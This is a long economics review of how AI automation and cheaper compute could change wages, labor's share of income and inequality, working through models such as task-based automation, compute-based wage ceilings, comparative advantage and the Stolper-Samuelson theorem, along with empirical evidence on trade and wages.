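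Korinek and Suh also consider compute that is useful only for tasks that AI has suddenly learned to do. The first chips earn as much as the people who do those tasks. As companies install more chips, wages and the return on compute both fall, while other capital earns more. Once people no longer do those tasks, wages start to rise again because workers elsewhere benefit from the additional output. The return on compute continues to fall until it matches the return on other capital.

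### Automating one task at a time

Machines take over some parts of human work before others, so economists who study automation often treat production as a long list of tasks. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adopts a framework from Daron Acemoglu and his coauthors in which either labor or capital does each task, depending on which is more efficient.

When machines become able to do another task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, where each additional worker is worth less. This displacement effect lowers the wage. The productivity effect raises it, because doing one task more cheaply increases output and makes the tasks that go with it more valuable. The wage rises overall if the productivity effect is larger, but in this framework labor's share of income falls in either case.

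Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the amount of computation they require and assume that tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. In their model, a machine does as much work as a person on any task it can do. The table applies their equations to an economy with four machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, where a worker earns $10 an hour before machines can do any of the tasks.

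| Tasks that machines can do | Hourly wage | Hourly rental per machine | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | $0.00 | 100% |
| 20% | $15.15 | $0.06 | 98% |
| 40% | $22.50 | $0.63 | 90% |
| 60% | $25.60 | $3.60 | 64% |
| 80% | $10.00 | $10.00 | 20% |
| 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 | 20% |

At first, machines are plentiful but can do few tasks, so each newly automated task puts them to better use. Workers can concentrate on the tasks that hold back output, and their pay rises. It peaks at about $26, when machines can do 55% of the tasks. After that, wages fall because the same machines are spread over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer. The rental rate on machines rises throughout, until labor stops being scarce.

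Workers earn the same as machines once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches machines' share of machines and workers combined. With four machines per worker, this threshold is 80%, even though only people can do the remaining 20% of tasks. Beyond the threshold, some workers do the same tasks as machines. The threshold would be 91% with ten machines per worker, and it does not depend on how well one task substitutes for another.

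The fall can be sudden. In an example by Korinek and Suh with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of only 0.2, wages grow rapidly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before that share reaches the 91% threshold. So rising wages in a partly automated economy are weak evidence that further automation will also raise them.

Building more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Suppose some work is always left for people, but a fixed percentage of it becomes automatable each year. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and their formula gives the following results.

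- If the remaining human tasks shrink by less than 9% a year, wages grow twice as fast as those tasks disappear. A rate of 1% gives wage growth of 2%.
- Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth. At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year, and at 17% by only 2%.
- Above 18%, investment cannot keep up, and the wage falls to what a machine earns.

Capital growth of 18% a year is far outside historical experience, so the exact limits matter less than the pattern. Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy that reaches full automation in 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. If a burst of automation leaves many tasks that are hard to automate, wages fall and then start to grow again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

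Even in the slow scenario, wages eventually fall if production depends on an input in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. When that input receives 10% of income and the remaining human tasks shrink by 1% a year, wages peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Investment slows because each additional machine has less land or fewer minerals to work with.

The size of the wage drop at full automation is less certain than the hump itself. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh chose one of many possible ways to make machines and workers interchangeable while leaving the rest of the economy the same. Another choice would give a different wage. In Trammell's example, robots replace people but both still use ordinary equipment, and the wage depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. If capital's exponent is one-third, the wage is 2.15 times as high when robots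 take ten times as much capital to build.

### The labor share that maximizes wages

The table above shows why a falling labor share need not hurt workers. As automation rises from 0% to 55%, labor's share falls from 100% to 72%, but the wage more than doubles. With ten machines per worker, the wage would peak at a labor share of 65%.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general version. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share of output. Under competition and constant returns to scale, and for a given level of technology, the share that maximizes the wage depends only on capital per hour of work. If labor's share is above that level, automation that reduces the share will raise wages.

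They then estimate that labor's share is too high in all twelve countries they study: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine other European countries. A 1% fall in the American labor share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. In the other countries, labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

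These estimates are much weaker than the theorem because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the unit used to measure capital. The American figure implies roughly $180 of capital per hour if labor's share is 62%. If the same capital is measured in hundreds of dollars, the number becomes 1.8. With the estimated elasticity unchanged, the formula then predicts that a 1% fall in labor's share would lower the wage by 0.6%.

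The reason is that the formula represents automation as a shift of weight from the quantity of labor to the quantity of capital, which easily raises output if the number for capital is large. That number can be compared with the number of workers in Korinek and Suh's model, where one unit of capital does the work of one person, but not when capital is measured in dollars.

Autor and Kausik also assume that labor's share changes because of technology or investment. They expect wages to fall too if labor's share falls because firms gain market power.

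### Wages in an economy run on compute

Capital and labor are hardest to tell apart under full automation. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what wages would be if enough compute could do any kind of work, including physical work through robots, and the amount of compute grew without limit.

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work, which might include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, also expands or becomes extremely valuable. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed in amount without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. Companies eventually use compute in all bottleneck work, because the fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy. They may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

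A worker in competition with AI then earns

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replicate the work.

People specialize in whichever of their possible tasks would take the most compute to replicate. Suppose a machine-hour costs $2, and replicating an hour of someone's work would take four machine-hours if they do bookkeeping or 15 if they do repairs. They will do repairs and earn $30 an hour. Supplementary work that companies leave to people pays less than it would cost to replicate, since otherwise companies would automate it.

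This is the same formula as Zhu's ceiling, but wages in Restrepo's model don't shrink toward zero, because the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling and the price of compute settles at a constant level in terms of goods. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) allows AI to improve further through the data it collects. When human tasks become scarce and valuable, the economy produces more of them, which generates data that make AI better at those tasks. Wages may rise at first, but they stagnate in the long run in this model too.

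Labor's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's model because the number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing. Labor's share cannot exceed the fraction of all work that people do, with work measured in units of compute. Restrepo uses figures of roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all computers as of 2023. With eight billion people, total computing power would have to grow at least 8,000-fold from that level before the limit on labor's share fell to one-half, or eight-million-fold at the highest estimate for the brain.

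Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Suppose 1% of workers, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI, where they produced what they used to produce and earned their old wages. Competitive markets already allocate workers so that no such move can raise total output. Those workers must therefore add at least as much to output where they are now, and under competition their wages equal what they add.

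Restrepo compares the wage after full automation with the wage in a world without any AI. In the task table, both are $10, so the table satisfies his result. But an economy that has already automated 60% of tasks would see its wage fall from $25.60 to $10. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) likewise object that it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers.

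Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay falls at times for some groups. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, wages can jump up or down with each advance. Workers lose the premium for having a scarce skill as soon as AI can do the last of their tasks.

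The argument about the zone without AI also assumes that people need nothing scarce except their own labor. Thompson and colleagues object that rare earth minerals may be scarce too. If people in the zone needed land, they would have to outbid AI users for it. Restrepo acknowledges this and shows that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, but that is little help to workers who own no land.

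Wages can also fall because workers lose their tools. Trammell gives an example where capital can either produce goods by itself or help people work. If it becomes much better at producing by itself while human productivity does not improve, its owners move it away from people. Wages then fall toward zero, even though the economy has constant returns to scale and no scarce land. Restrepo's starting point has no compute or other capital, so the workers in the zone have no tools to lose.

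Another condition is that the labor market is competitive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay workers more than they could earn in similar jobs elsewhere. This extra pay, an economic rent, gives employers an additional reason to automate those jobs. Workers who lose them also lose the rent, so their average pay falls by more than it would in a competitive market.

Thompson and colleagues' other objections make Restrepo's end state less certain or more distant. Some work is valuable because a person does it, as in sports, although they accept that growth could continue without automating such work. Restrepo also takes the growth of compute as given. If that growth slows, human labor could remain cheaper for many tasks long after AI can do them. They cite a study of computer vision that estimated this would last for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

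Wages would do better if AI also did research. When Restrepo adds AI research to his model, technology improves as compute grows, which raises the value of both compute and human work. If compute grows by 30% a year and his parameter for how fast the effort needed for new ideas rises is set to 3, a plausible-looking but arbitrary value, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 40%. Labor's share of income still goes to zero, even though each worker's pay keeps rising.

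### Does comparative advantage guarantee well-paid work?

Economists often answer fears about AI with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain from trade if each specializes in the work for which it gives up less than the other would. *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that less skilled people find work today because the people who could do their jobs better are busy with other work.

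In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines an amount of compute that can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or an hour of engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The doctor still gets the job, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000.

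But if companies build so much compute that the same amount rents for $500 an hour, competition lowers the price of an AI appointment to $500. The human appointment is worth a fifth as much, so patients will pay no more than $100 for it. If the compute rents for $50, the doctor earns $10. In all these cases, the doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine as long as human engineers are even further behind AI, but comparative advantage "determines allocation, not price," as Zhu writes.

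The Noahpinion post answers that compute will not become cheap in this sense, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it and the cost of diverting it to medicine will keep rising. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. With fixed technology, the price of compute stops falling at some level above zero, which gives wages a stable value, but that price does not rise as society gets richer. It rises only if technology keeps improving.

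When Noah Smith republished the post in 2026, he stressed that well-paid work is possible but not certain, and that it depends on limits to AI that don't apply to people, such as scarce chips or legal restrictions on data centers. Limits on energy and land don't qualify, because people need those too. The post compares people with horses, which lost out to motor vehicles even though their food became cheaper, because city land and human care had better uses.

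Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage does not determine how the gains from trade are divided, and that wages fall with the price of compute if compute becomes cheap enough. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs either.

Gains from trade guarantee only that people need not do worse than they would without trading with AI. Without that trade, someone with a farm and tools could make a decent living, but someone who has to rent land at a price that data centers are willing to pay could be left with almost nothing.

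Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that when people were the only workers, wages could not stay below what it costs to keep a person alive, because the workforce would shrink. If AI can do all human work, that limit disappears, and wages can fall to what it costs to run the AI. Barnett's personal guess is that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. Even then, people could also live on dividends or government support.

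Trammell thinks scarce natural resources hold wages down only weakly for now, because they receive a small share of income. In the power site example, where the site receives 10% of income, the total work done by people and machines has to grow a thousandfold before the wage halves, and doubling productivity would offset the fall. Barnett agrees that technology could keep wages rising for many years but expects it to run into physical limits eventually. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

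Their disagreement depends partly on how easily the economy can use less land and energy per machine. The example assumes that the owners of sites always receive 10% of income. If machines are poor substitutes for land and energy, that share would grow as compute becomes abundant, and wages would fall faster than in the table.

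## How has the theorem fared with many factors and in data on trade?

The economy described so far has mostly had two goods and one kind of labor. Adding more goods and kinds of labor weakens the theorem's predictions, which partly explains its mixed record in tests against trade data.

### What survives with more goods and factors

*The Relevance of the Two-Sector Production Model in Trade Theory* (Jones and Scheinkman, 1977) showed that a rise in the price of one good generally still helps some factor and hurts another. Suppose the price of software rises by 10% and no other price changes. The cost of making software must then rise by 10% too. That increase is a weighted average of the changes in pay of the factors used to make it, so at least one factor's pay must rise by 10% or more. If that factor also helps to make a good whose price hasn't changed, another factor used in that good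 must lose, or the good would cost more to make than it sells for. Economists therefore say that each good has a "friend" and an "enemy" among the factors.

This result doesn't identify the friend or the enemy. Stronger versions of the theorem do, but they need stronger assumptions. Slaughter (2000), in *What Are the Results of Product-Price Studies and What Can We Learn*, draws on the trade economist Alan Deardorff's list of versions. In the strong version, there are as many goods as factors, and each good has its own matching factor. A rise in a good's price raises the real return of its matching factor and lowers those of all the others, but only under restrictive conditions on technology. In a weaker version, the matching factor still gains, but the others may gain or lose.

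An example with three industries shows the difference. Software uses compute and office workers, care uses compute and manual workers, and hotels use both kinds of workers but no compute. The price of software rises by 10%, and the other prices stay the same.

| | Share of software's cost | Share of care's cost | Share of hotels' cost | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 70% | 20% | 0% | +12.9% |
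| Office workers | 30% | 0% | 50% | +3.2% |
| Manual workers | 0% | 80% | 50% | −3.2% |

The return to compute rises more than the price of software, as the weaker version predicts. The strong version fails because office workers can buy more care and hotel stays than before. If the two groups of workers earn the same total income, the average wage in dollars doesn't change, and workers as a whole lose only because software costs more.

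*Neighborhood Production Structures, with an Application to the Theory of International Trade* (Jones and Kierzkowski, 1986) studies economies of this kind, in which each industry uses two factors and each factor works in two industries. The more expensive compute forces down manual wages in care, so hotels can pay office workers more. Both of software's factors end up gaining if the number of industries is odd, but if it is even, one gains and the other loses, as in the original theorem. No real economy has such a neat structure, but the example shows that workers' pay can depend on industries that seem to have little to do with software.

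So the general theorem does not predict that labor as a whole loses when a compute-intensive good such as software becomes more expensive. The strong version would predict that loss if compute were the factor matched to software, but few economies are likely to meet the strong version's conditions. Under those conditions, if the price of a good matched to one kind of worker rose, those workers would gain, while all other workers and the owners of compute would lose.

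Some weaker statements hold for any number of goods and factors. On average, factors that work mainly in industries with rising prices gain relative to the others. Neary (1985), in *Two-by-Two International Trade Theory with Many Goods and Factors*, derived similar results by sorting the goods into two groups and the factors into two groups. These results describe groups or averages, so a particular worker can do worse than the group.

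### When machines cannot change industry

If there are more factors than goods, the prices of goods alone no longer determine pay. For example, two goods provide two cost equations, which cannot determine three rates of pay. Pay also depends on how much of each factor the economy has, even if it is small and open.

In the best-known model of this kind, the specific-factors model, workers can change industry but each industry has its own capital. Suppose machines cannot move between software and care, so the two industries' machines count as two factors. Software has 60 hours of labor and 1,400 machine-hours, while care has 240 hours of labor and 600 machine-hours. The elasticity of substitution between labor and machines is 1 in both industries.

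The world price of software rises by 10%. Software firms want to expand, and they can hire more workers but not add machines. As workers move from care to software, each software worker has fewer machines to work with, so an additional worker adds less to output there, while an additional worker in care adds more because each worker there has more machines. After about 8 hours of labor have moved, both industries are willing to pay the same wage again, 0.7% higher than before.

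Software's machines now have more workers and a higher price for what they make, so their rental rate rises by 14%. Care firms pay higher wages but get no more for their product, and the rental rate on their machines falls by 2.7%. The changes line up as

return to software's machines > software's price > wage > care's price > return to care's machines.

Magnification therefore affects the factors that cannot move. The wage change falls between the two price changes, so an hour's wage buys 0.7% more care but 8.5% less software. Whether workers gain depends on what they buy, an ambiguity that Stolper and Samuelson had avoided. Workers who spend more than about 7% of their income on software lose. If the price of care rises by 10% instead, the wage rises by 9.3%, and most workers gain.

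| | Software 10% dearer, machines stuck | Software 10% dearer, machines mobile | Care 10% dearer, machines stuck | Care 10% dearer, machines mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | +0.7% | −4% | +9.3% | +14% |
| Return to software's machines | +14% | +16% | −4% | −6% |
| Return to care's machines | −2.7% | +16% | +12.7% | −6% |

In the 1970s, Michael Mussa and Peter Neary connected this short run with the long run of the Stolper-Samuelson theorem. Machines earn a higher return in software than in care, so owners gradually move them out of care. Each machine-hour that leaves care releases about 0.4 hours of labor, but at the initial mix of inputs, software uses only about 0.04 hours of labor with it, so the wage falls until firms hire everyone. Lower wages leave more for machine owners in both industries, so the return in software rises further even as more machines arrive there.

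Owners of machines in the care sector lose at first and gain in the long run, so they might oppose a policy that would eventually make them richer. Dutt reports that people lobby mainly with others in their industry, and that conflicts between labor and capital appear when factors can move more easily between industries.

The model also changes the earlier finding that more compute does not affect pay in a small country that makes both goods. If world prices stay the same and software gets 10% more machines that cannot leave the industry, the wage rises by about 0.5%. The rental rate falls by 0.2% in software and by 1.9% in care, which has to compete for workers.

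With AI, though, workers are more likely than machines to be stuck in one industry. Suppose compute can move between industries, but software employs only programmers and care employs only nurses. With the same cost shares and an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the price of software lowers programmers' pay by about 13% and the return on compute by about 9%, and raises nurses' pay by about 2%. Under the original theorem, the same price fall would raise all workers' pay by 4%.

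### American prices and wages

Between 1979 and 1993, the real hourly earnings of American men with only a high-school education fell by 20%. If trade had widened the pay gap between skilled and less-skilled workers in the way the theorem describes, goods made mostly by skilled workers should have become more expensive relative to other goods.

Slaughter reviewed nine studies that looked for such price changes. In one of the earliest, Robert Lawrence and Slaughter compared price changes in manufacturing industries during the 1980s with each industry's ratio of nonproduction to production workers, a rough measure of skill. They found that prices had not risen faster in the industries that used more skill. Jeffrey Sachs and Howard Shatz treated the computer industry separately, because its prices were hard to measure, and found that prices had risen faster in the industries that used more skill.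 Slaughter's own calculations showed the same pattern only when computers were treated separately.

Later studies used the cost equations directly. With 450 industries and a handful of inputs, no set of pay changes satisfies every equation, so researchers used regression to find the set that fit best. They then compared these "mandated" wage changes with the actual ones.

| Period | Prices of traded manufactured goods | Implied wage gap |
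|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Skill-intensive goods became slightly cheaper relative to others | Narrower |
| 1970s | Goods made by less-skilled workers became cheaper relative to others | Wider |
| 1980s | No clear pattern | Little change |
| Early 1990s, all industries | Skill-intensive goods did not become relatively dearer | Narrower, if anything |

Alan Krueger used data from 150 of the 450 manufacturing industries and found that prices in the 1990s implied a wider wage gap. When Slaughter repeated the calculation with all 450, the result reversed.

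Leamer called the 1970s the "Stolper-Samuelson decade." Textile and clothing prices fell by 30% relative to overall producer prices that decade. But the finding depends on giving larger industries more weight, and Leamer's unweighted estimates were completely different. In theory, every industry should count equally, because any industry that stays in business ties prices to wages. The weights could still be justified if the data on small industries are worse.

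The timing also fits the theorem poorly, because by most measures the wage gap widened in the 1980s, after the main fall in prices. Slaughter suggests that pay may have responded slowly, and cites evidence that people in depressed American states can take five to ten years to move away. Such a delay is plausible, but if researchers can choose its length after seeing the data, they can fit the theorem to almost any history.

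None of the nine studies used data on tariffs or transport costs, so they could not establish how much of any price change was due to trade. The weak evidence for the 1980s therefore counts more directly against the claim that trade had changed prices enough to matter than against the theorem. The theorem predicts no change in relative pay when prices and technology stay the same, so the evidence does not clearly refute it. Leamer had already argued in *Trade, Wages and Revolving Door Ideas* that "the jury should remain out" until researchers properly linked their estimates to the theory.

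Evidence from inside industries is harder to reconcile with a trade explanation. The theorem predicts that when skilled workers become more expensive, every industry will use fewer of them for each less-skilled worker, but researchers found that American industries were using more. Burstein and Vogel (2012) list another reason for doubting the standard theory, which is that workers and capital mostly moved within industries rather than between them. Many economists therefore concluded that technology had increased the demand for skill. Dutt adds that imports from developing countries were too small a part of the American economy to explain such a broad change.

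Imports from developing countries grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s. Conventional theory suggests that these cheaper imports widened the American wage gap, but Edwards and Lawrence (2010), in *US Trade and Wages*, consider the theory's implications misleading. One possible reason is that American firms no longer make the same goods. If so, cheaper imports only help workers, by lowering the prices they pay.

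Studies of Chinese competition instead compared local labor markets within the United States. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that manufacturing employment, wages and labor force participation fell in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports. Dutt notes that this fits the original theorem less well than it fits a model in which workers cannot easily move. Comparing places can reveal local losses even if prices have little effect on the national wage gap.

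### Wage gaps in poor countries

The popular form of the theorem predicts that trade will raise the pay of less-skilled workers relative to skilled workers in poor countries, where less-skilled labor is abundant. *Distributional Effects of Globalization in Developing Countries* (Goldberg and Pavcnik, 2007) reviewed evidence from several developing countries in the 1980s and 1990s. NBER's summary of their work describes "overwhelming evidence" that less-skilled workers generally did not gain relative to more-skilled ones. In Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, the share of skilled workers also rose within most industries.

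Defenders of the theorem reply that researchers need to look at which industries lost protection. *A Review of the Globalization Literature* reports that tariffs in Mexico, Colombia, Morocco and Brazil had mainly protected less-skilled workers. Cutting them lowered the prices of the goods those workers made, so the theorem predicts a wider wage gap. Defenders who argue this way keep the theorem's precise claim about prices and pay but give up the popular claim that freer trade benefits a country's abundant factor.

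Dutt sees two problems with this defense. It is unclear why a country with many less-skilled workers would protect the industries that depend on them, although competition from China may be one reason. If the defense were right, workers should also have moved from industries whose prices fell to those whose prices rose, but researchers did not observe this.

The specific-factors model may be the right one if workers could not move between industries. Goldberg and Pavcnik (2005) studied Colombia's tariff cuts and found that wages in industries that lost more protection fell relative to the rest of the economy. If labor were fully mobile, similar workers would earn the same in every industry. The result could also mean that protected firms had been sharing economic rents with their workers, and that those rents disappeared when tariffs were cut.

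Another reply is that a country's abundant factor depends on its trading partners. Suppose a rich country has one skilled worker for every less-skilled worker, a middle-income country has one for every two, and a poor country has one for every ten. Skilled workers are scarce in the middle-income country compared with the rich country but abundant compared with the poor one. If the poor country starts to export clothing, clothing workers in the middle-income country may lose. The clearest test of the theorem would therefore be in the poorest countries, but much of the evidence comes from middle-income Latin America.

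Davis and Mishra (2007), in *Stolper-Samuelson Is Dead*, go further and reject the popular theorem as a guide to the effects of opening to trade in poor countries. The theorem assumes that imports compete closely with local products and that each country makes every good. If a poor country imports machines it has never made, cheaper machines do not close local factories or displace workers. They may raise demand for the skilled workers who operate them.

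Outsourcing can explain why the wage gap widened in both rich and poor countries. In Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson's account, American firms move some stages of production to Mexico. These stages use little skill by American standards but a lot by Mexican standards, so moving them raises the average skill used in production in both countries. The original theorem does not cover this case because it treats each good as made in a single stage, which cannot be split between countries.

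Trade may also change technology. Firms that face more foreign competition may innovate to survive, and firms in developing countries may import machines that need skilled operators. Trade would then contribute to the wage gap through technology, which the theorem holds constant. Dutt also describes models in which trade helps the most productive firms within each industry to expand. If these firms employ more skilled workers, demand for skill rises even though no industry grows at another's expense. In model simulations, this effect was stronger than the effect of movement between industries, on which the theorem depends.

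Some of these explanations reconcile the theorem with the evidence by showing that its conditions did not hold, but they also make it less useful for forecasting. Many countries opened to trade during a crisis while also deregulating industries and letting in foreign capital, so researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of goods prices.

### Where the theorem did well

The theorem did better in the late nineteenth century. O'Rourke and Williamson (1992), in *Were Heckscher and Ohlin Right?*, studied Britain and the United States as trade brought their goods prices closer together. In their model, this price convergence accounted for at least half of the convergence in real wages.

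The theorem's clearest success concerns wages relative to land rents. Land was abundant in the New World and scarce in Europe, so trade should have raised land rents relative to wages in the Americas and lowered them in Europe. *Land, Labor and the Wage-Rental Ratio* (1992) found that the ratio of wages to rents rose sharply in the Old World and collapsed in the New. It also considered migration, capital accumulation and the disappearance of the frontier, which affected the ratio too. In 1999, O'Rourke and Williamson credited migration with most of the convergence in wages between countries, so the 1992 result does not mean that trade was the main influence everywhere.

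The pattern may have begun earlier. O'Rourke and Williamson (2002) report in *From Malthus to Ohlin* that European wages fell relative to land rents for centuries, until the trend reversed early in the nineteenth century. They found that opening to trade mattered as much for this reversal as industrialization did.

These cases suited the theorem unusually well. European farmers grew the same grain that Europe imported from America, so imports competed directly with local production. Land and labor were also easier to tell apart than skilled and less-skilled workers. AI is closer to the modern cases because it changes both production methods and prices at once and affects workers differently.

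### Compute, exposed workers and other workers

A three-factor version of the model can separate compute, workers whose tasks AI can take over ("exposed" workers) and other workers. If, as before, ten machine-hours can replace an hour of exposed work and employers use both machines and people for that work, the pay of exposed workers changes in proportion to the rental rate of compute. Compute and exposed workers then act as one factor in the cost equations, and other workers are the second.

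In the running example, suppose exposed workers account for 20% of the cost of each good, and all other workers account for 10% of the cost of software and 60% of the cost of care. The table shows two changes in a small open economy that continues to make both goods.

| | Share of income | Software's price falls 10% | Replacing exposed workers takes 10% less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 40% | −12% | +2% |
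| Exposed workers | 20% | −12% | −8% |
| Other workers | 40% | +8% | +2% |
| Average wage | | +1.3% | −1.3% |

When software becomes cheaper on the world market, exposed workers lose as much in dollars as owners of compute do. Other workers gain more than the 4% that all workers gained in the two-factor model. The slight rise in the average wage hides a 20-point gap between the two groups of workers.

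In the last column, the prices of both goods are fixed and machines initially do only a small part of the exposed work. Exposed workers' wages fall 10% relative to the rental rate. Their lower pay reduces costs in both industries, and competition among firms passes the saving on to compute and other workers. The two groups gain equally here because exposed workers account for the same share of both goods' costs.

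Real workers do not divide neatly into two groups, because people who lose one task can compete for another. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, model this with a continuous range of skills and a continuous range of tasks ordered by complexity. More-skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks, and machines can take over any task they can do more cheaply than workers.

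Automation often starts with tasks of intermediate complexity. Even if machines could do the simplest tasks, the people who do them may earn too little for automation to be worthwhile. As machines become cheaper, they take over both simpler and more complex tasks, and displaced workers move toward simpler or more complex work. They then compete with the people already doing that work, so automation also affects workers whose own tasks have not been automated. The relative losses are largest for workers whose tasks are closest in complexity to the automated ones, and shrink as the difference in complexity grows.

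In this model, cheaper machines always raise the average wage. If capital receives 16% of income, making it 10% more productive raises the average wage by about 1.9%. Like Caselli and Manning's results, this one depends on constant returns, competition and a supply of machines at constant cost. Some workers' wages can still fall, especially early on, when machines do few tasks and the savings are small. Once machines do enough of the work, making them even cheaper can raise everyone's wage.

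The workers most at risk are those whose strengths and weaknesses resemble those of machines. Suppose a worker's productivity relative to a machine varies by no more than 5% across tasks. If machines become 20% cheaper, the worker's real wage must fall by at least 16%, because the worker can't switch to a task where machines do much worse by comparison. Someone who is far better than a machine at a few tasks can switch to those.

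Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to American wages in 1980 and to estimates of how automation changed them up to 2016. Over that period, the cost of equipment and software fell by 79%. According to the estimates, automation widened the gap between the 90th percentile of wages and the median by about 17%, but slightly narrowed the gap between the 30th and 10th percentiles. The model reproduces these changes in inequality well but is less accurate about the level of wages. It predicts that automation raised the median wage by about 35%, while the estimates put the effect near zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing think the two differ because cheaper capital in the model also improves machines in tasks that were already automated, an effect the estimates leave out.

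Another 79% fall in machine costs would increase inequality by more than the first did, because automation would reach further down the wage distribution. Acemoglu and Loebbing model AI differently, as an improvement in machines mainly at tasks that people still do. They set the total gain in output equal to that from the 79% fall in costs, so that only its distribution differs. Low-wage workers do worse with AI than with the fall in costs, and the highest-paid workers do better. AI displaces more people and does less to make existing automation cheaper, a change that helps workers of every kind.

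If machines eventually take over all the simplest tasks, workers at the bottom can no longer move to simpler work. Further automation then raises inequality across the whole range of skills. A higher minimum wage can lead machines to take over these tasks sooner by making low-wage workers more expensive to employ. In the fitted model, raising the minimum from $10.35 to about $16 an hour increases wages by up to 10% at the bottom and lowers them by up to 5% at the top, but employment falls by about 10%.

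The prediction that the highest-paid workers gain depends on machines remaining relatively worse at the most complex tasks. The model also allows the reverse case, in which machines take over the most complex tasks and people keep the simpler ones. Acemoglu and Loebbing's fitted model does not produce this outcome, but it uses automation data that end in 2016–17. If AI's advantage over people is greater in legal analysis than in cleaning a hotel room, workers near the top of the pay scale could lose the most.

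## What happens to workers in a country that buys its AI from abroad?

Most countries import their AI. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, most foundation-model development and cloud computing takes place in the United States, China and a few EU economies. Other countries buy AI services at prices they cannot influence, so trade theory's model of a small open economy fits them better than it fits the big AI producers. Because the owners of the compute live abroad, the conflict within an importing country is mainly between workers who gain from cheaper AI and workers who lose from it.

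### AI as an imported input

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treat AI as an input that a country can import. Their benchmark model has two goods with fixed world prices. Both goods require skilled and unskilled labor, and one also requires AI.

Suppose care firms divide their costs equally between skilled and unskilled workers. Software firms spend 60% of their costs on skilled workers, 20% on unskilled workers and 20% on imported AI. (These shares replace the earlier ones because the compute is now abroad.) Using *s* for the skilled wage, *u* for the unskilled wage and *x* for the price of AI, zero profit at fixed goods prices requires

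0 = 0.5 ŝ + 0.5 û

0 = 0.6 ŝ + 0.2 û + 0.2 x̂

If AI becomes 10% cheaper, software firms save 2% of their costs. They expand and compete for workers, which raises the skilled wage by 5% and lowers the unskilled wage by 5%. This is the magnification effect again, with a 2% cost saving in place of a 2% price rise.

Suppose the country makes $60 of care and $50 of software, and spends $10 on imported AI. Skilled workers earn $60 and unskilled workers earn $40. After the price cut, skilled workers' earnings rise to $63 and unskilled workers' earnings fall to $38, so national income rises from $100 to $101. The extra dollar is what the country saves on its AI imports. Skilled workers could compensate unskilled workers for their loss and still be better off.

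As before, the effect of a small change on wages depends only on the cost shares if goods prices are fixed. If unskilled workers made up 60% of software firms' costs and skilled workers 20%, the same price cut would raise the unskilled wage by 5% and lower the skilled wage by 5%.

### How the loser can change

Large price changes are different because they alter the cost shares. Software firms might start with many unskilled workers doing routine jobs. Once AI takes over those jobs, most of the remaining employees are skilled, and further price cuts favor skilled workers. If AI later becomes cheap enough to replace skilled workers too, unskilled workers could again make up most of the payroll.

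With only one such switch, unskilled workers who lose when AI arrives gain if it then becomes more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton show that with two switches, these workers can lose both times, and call this "double harm."

Their numerical example gives software firms three ways to make a unit of software:

- 0.4 hours of skilled labor and 1.2 hours of unskilled labor, without AI
- 1 hour of skilled labor, 0.4 hours of unskilled labor and 0.6 units of AI
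- 0.15 hours of skilled labor, 0.45 hours of unskilled labor and 3.5 units of AI

A unit of care takes 0.5 hours of skilled labor and 0.45 hours of unskilled labor. If both groups initially earn $20 an hour and the country makes both goods, wages change as follows.

| Price of a unit of AI | Skilled wage | Unskilled wage |
|---|---|---|
| Above $6.67 (nobody uses it) | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $6.00 | $20.46 | $19.85 |
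| $5.72 | $20.66 | $19.78 |
| $5.70 | $20.62 | $19.91 |
| $5.00 | $18.59 | $26.03 |

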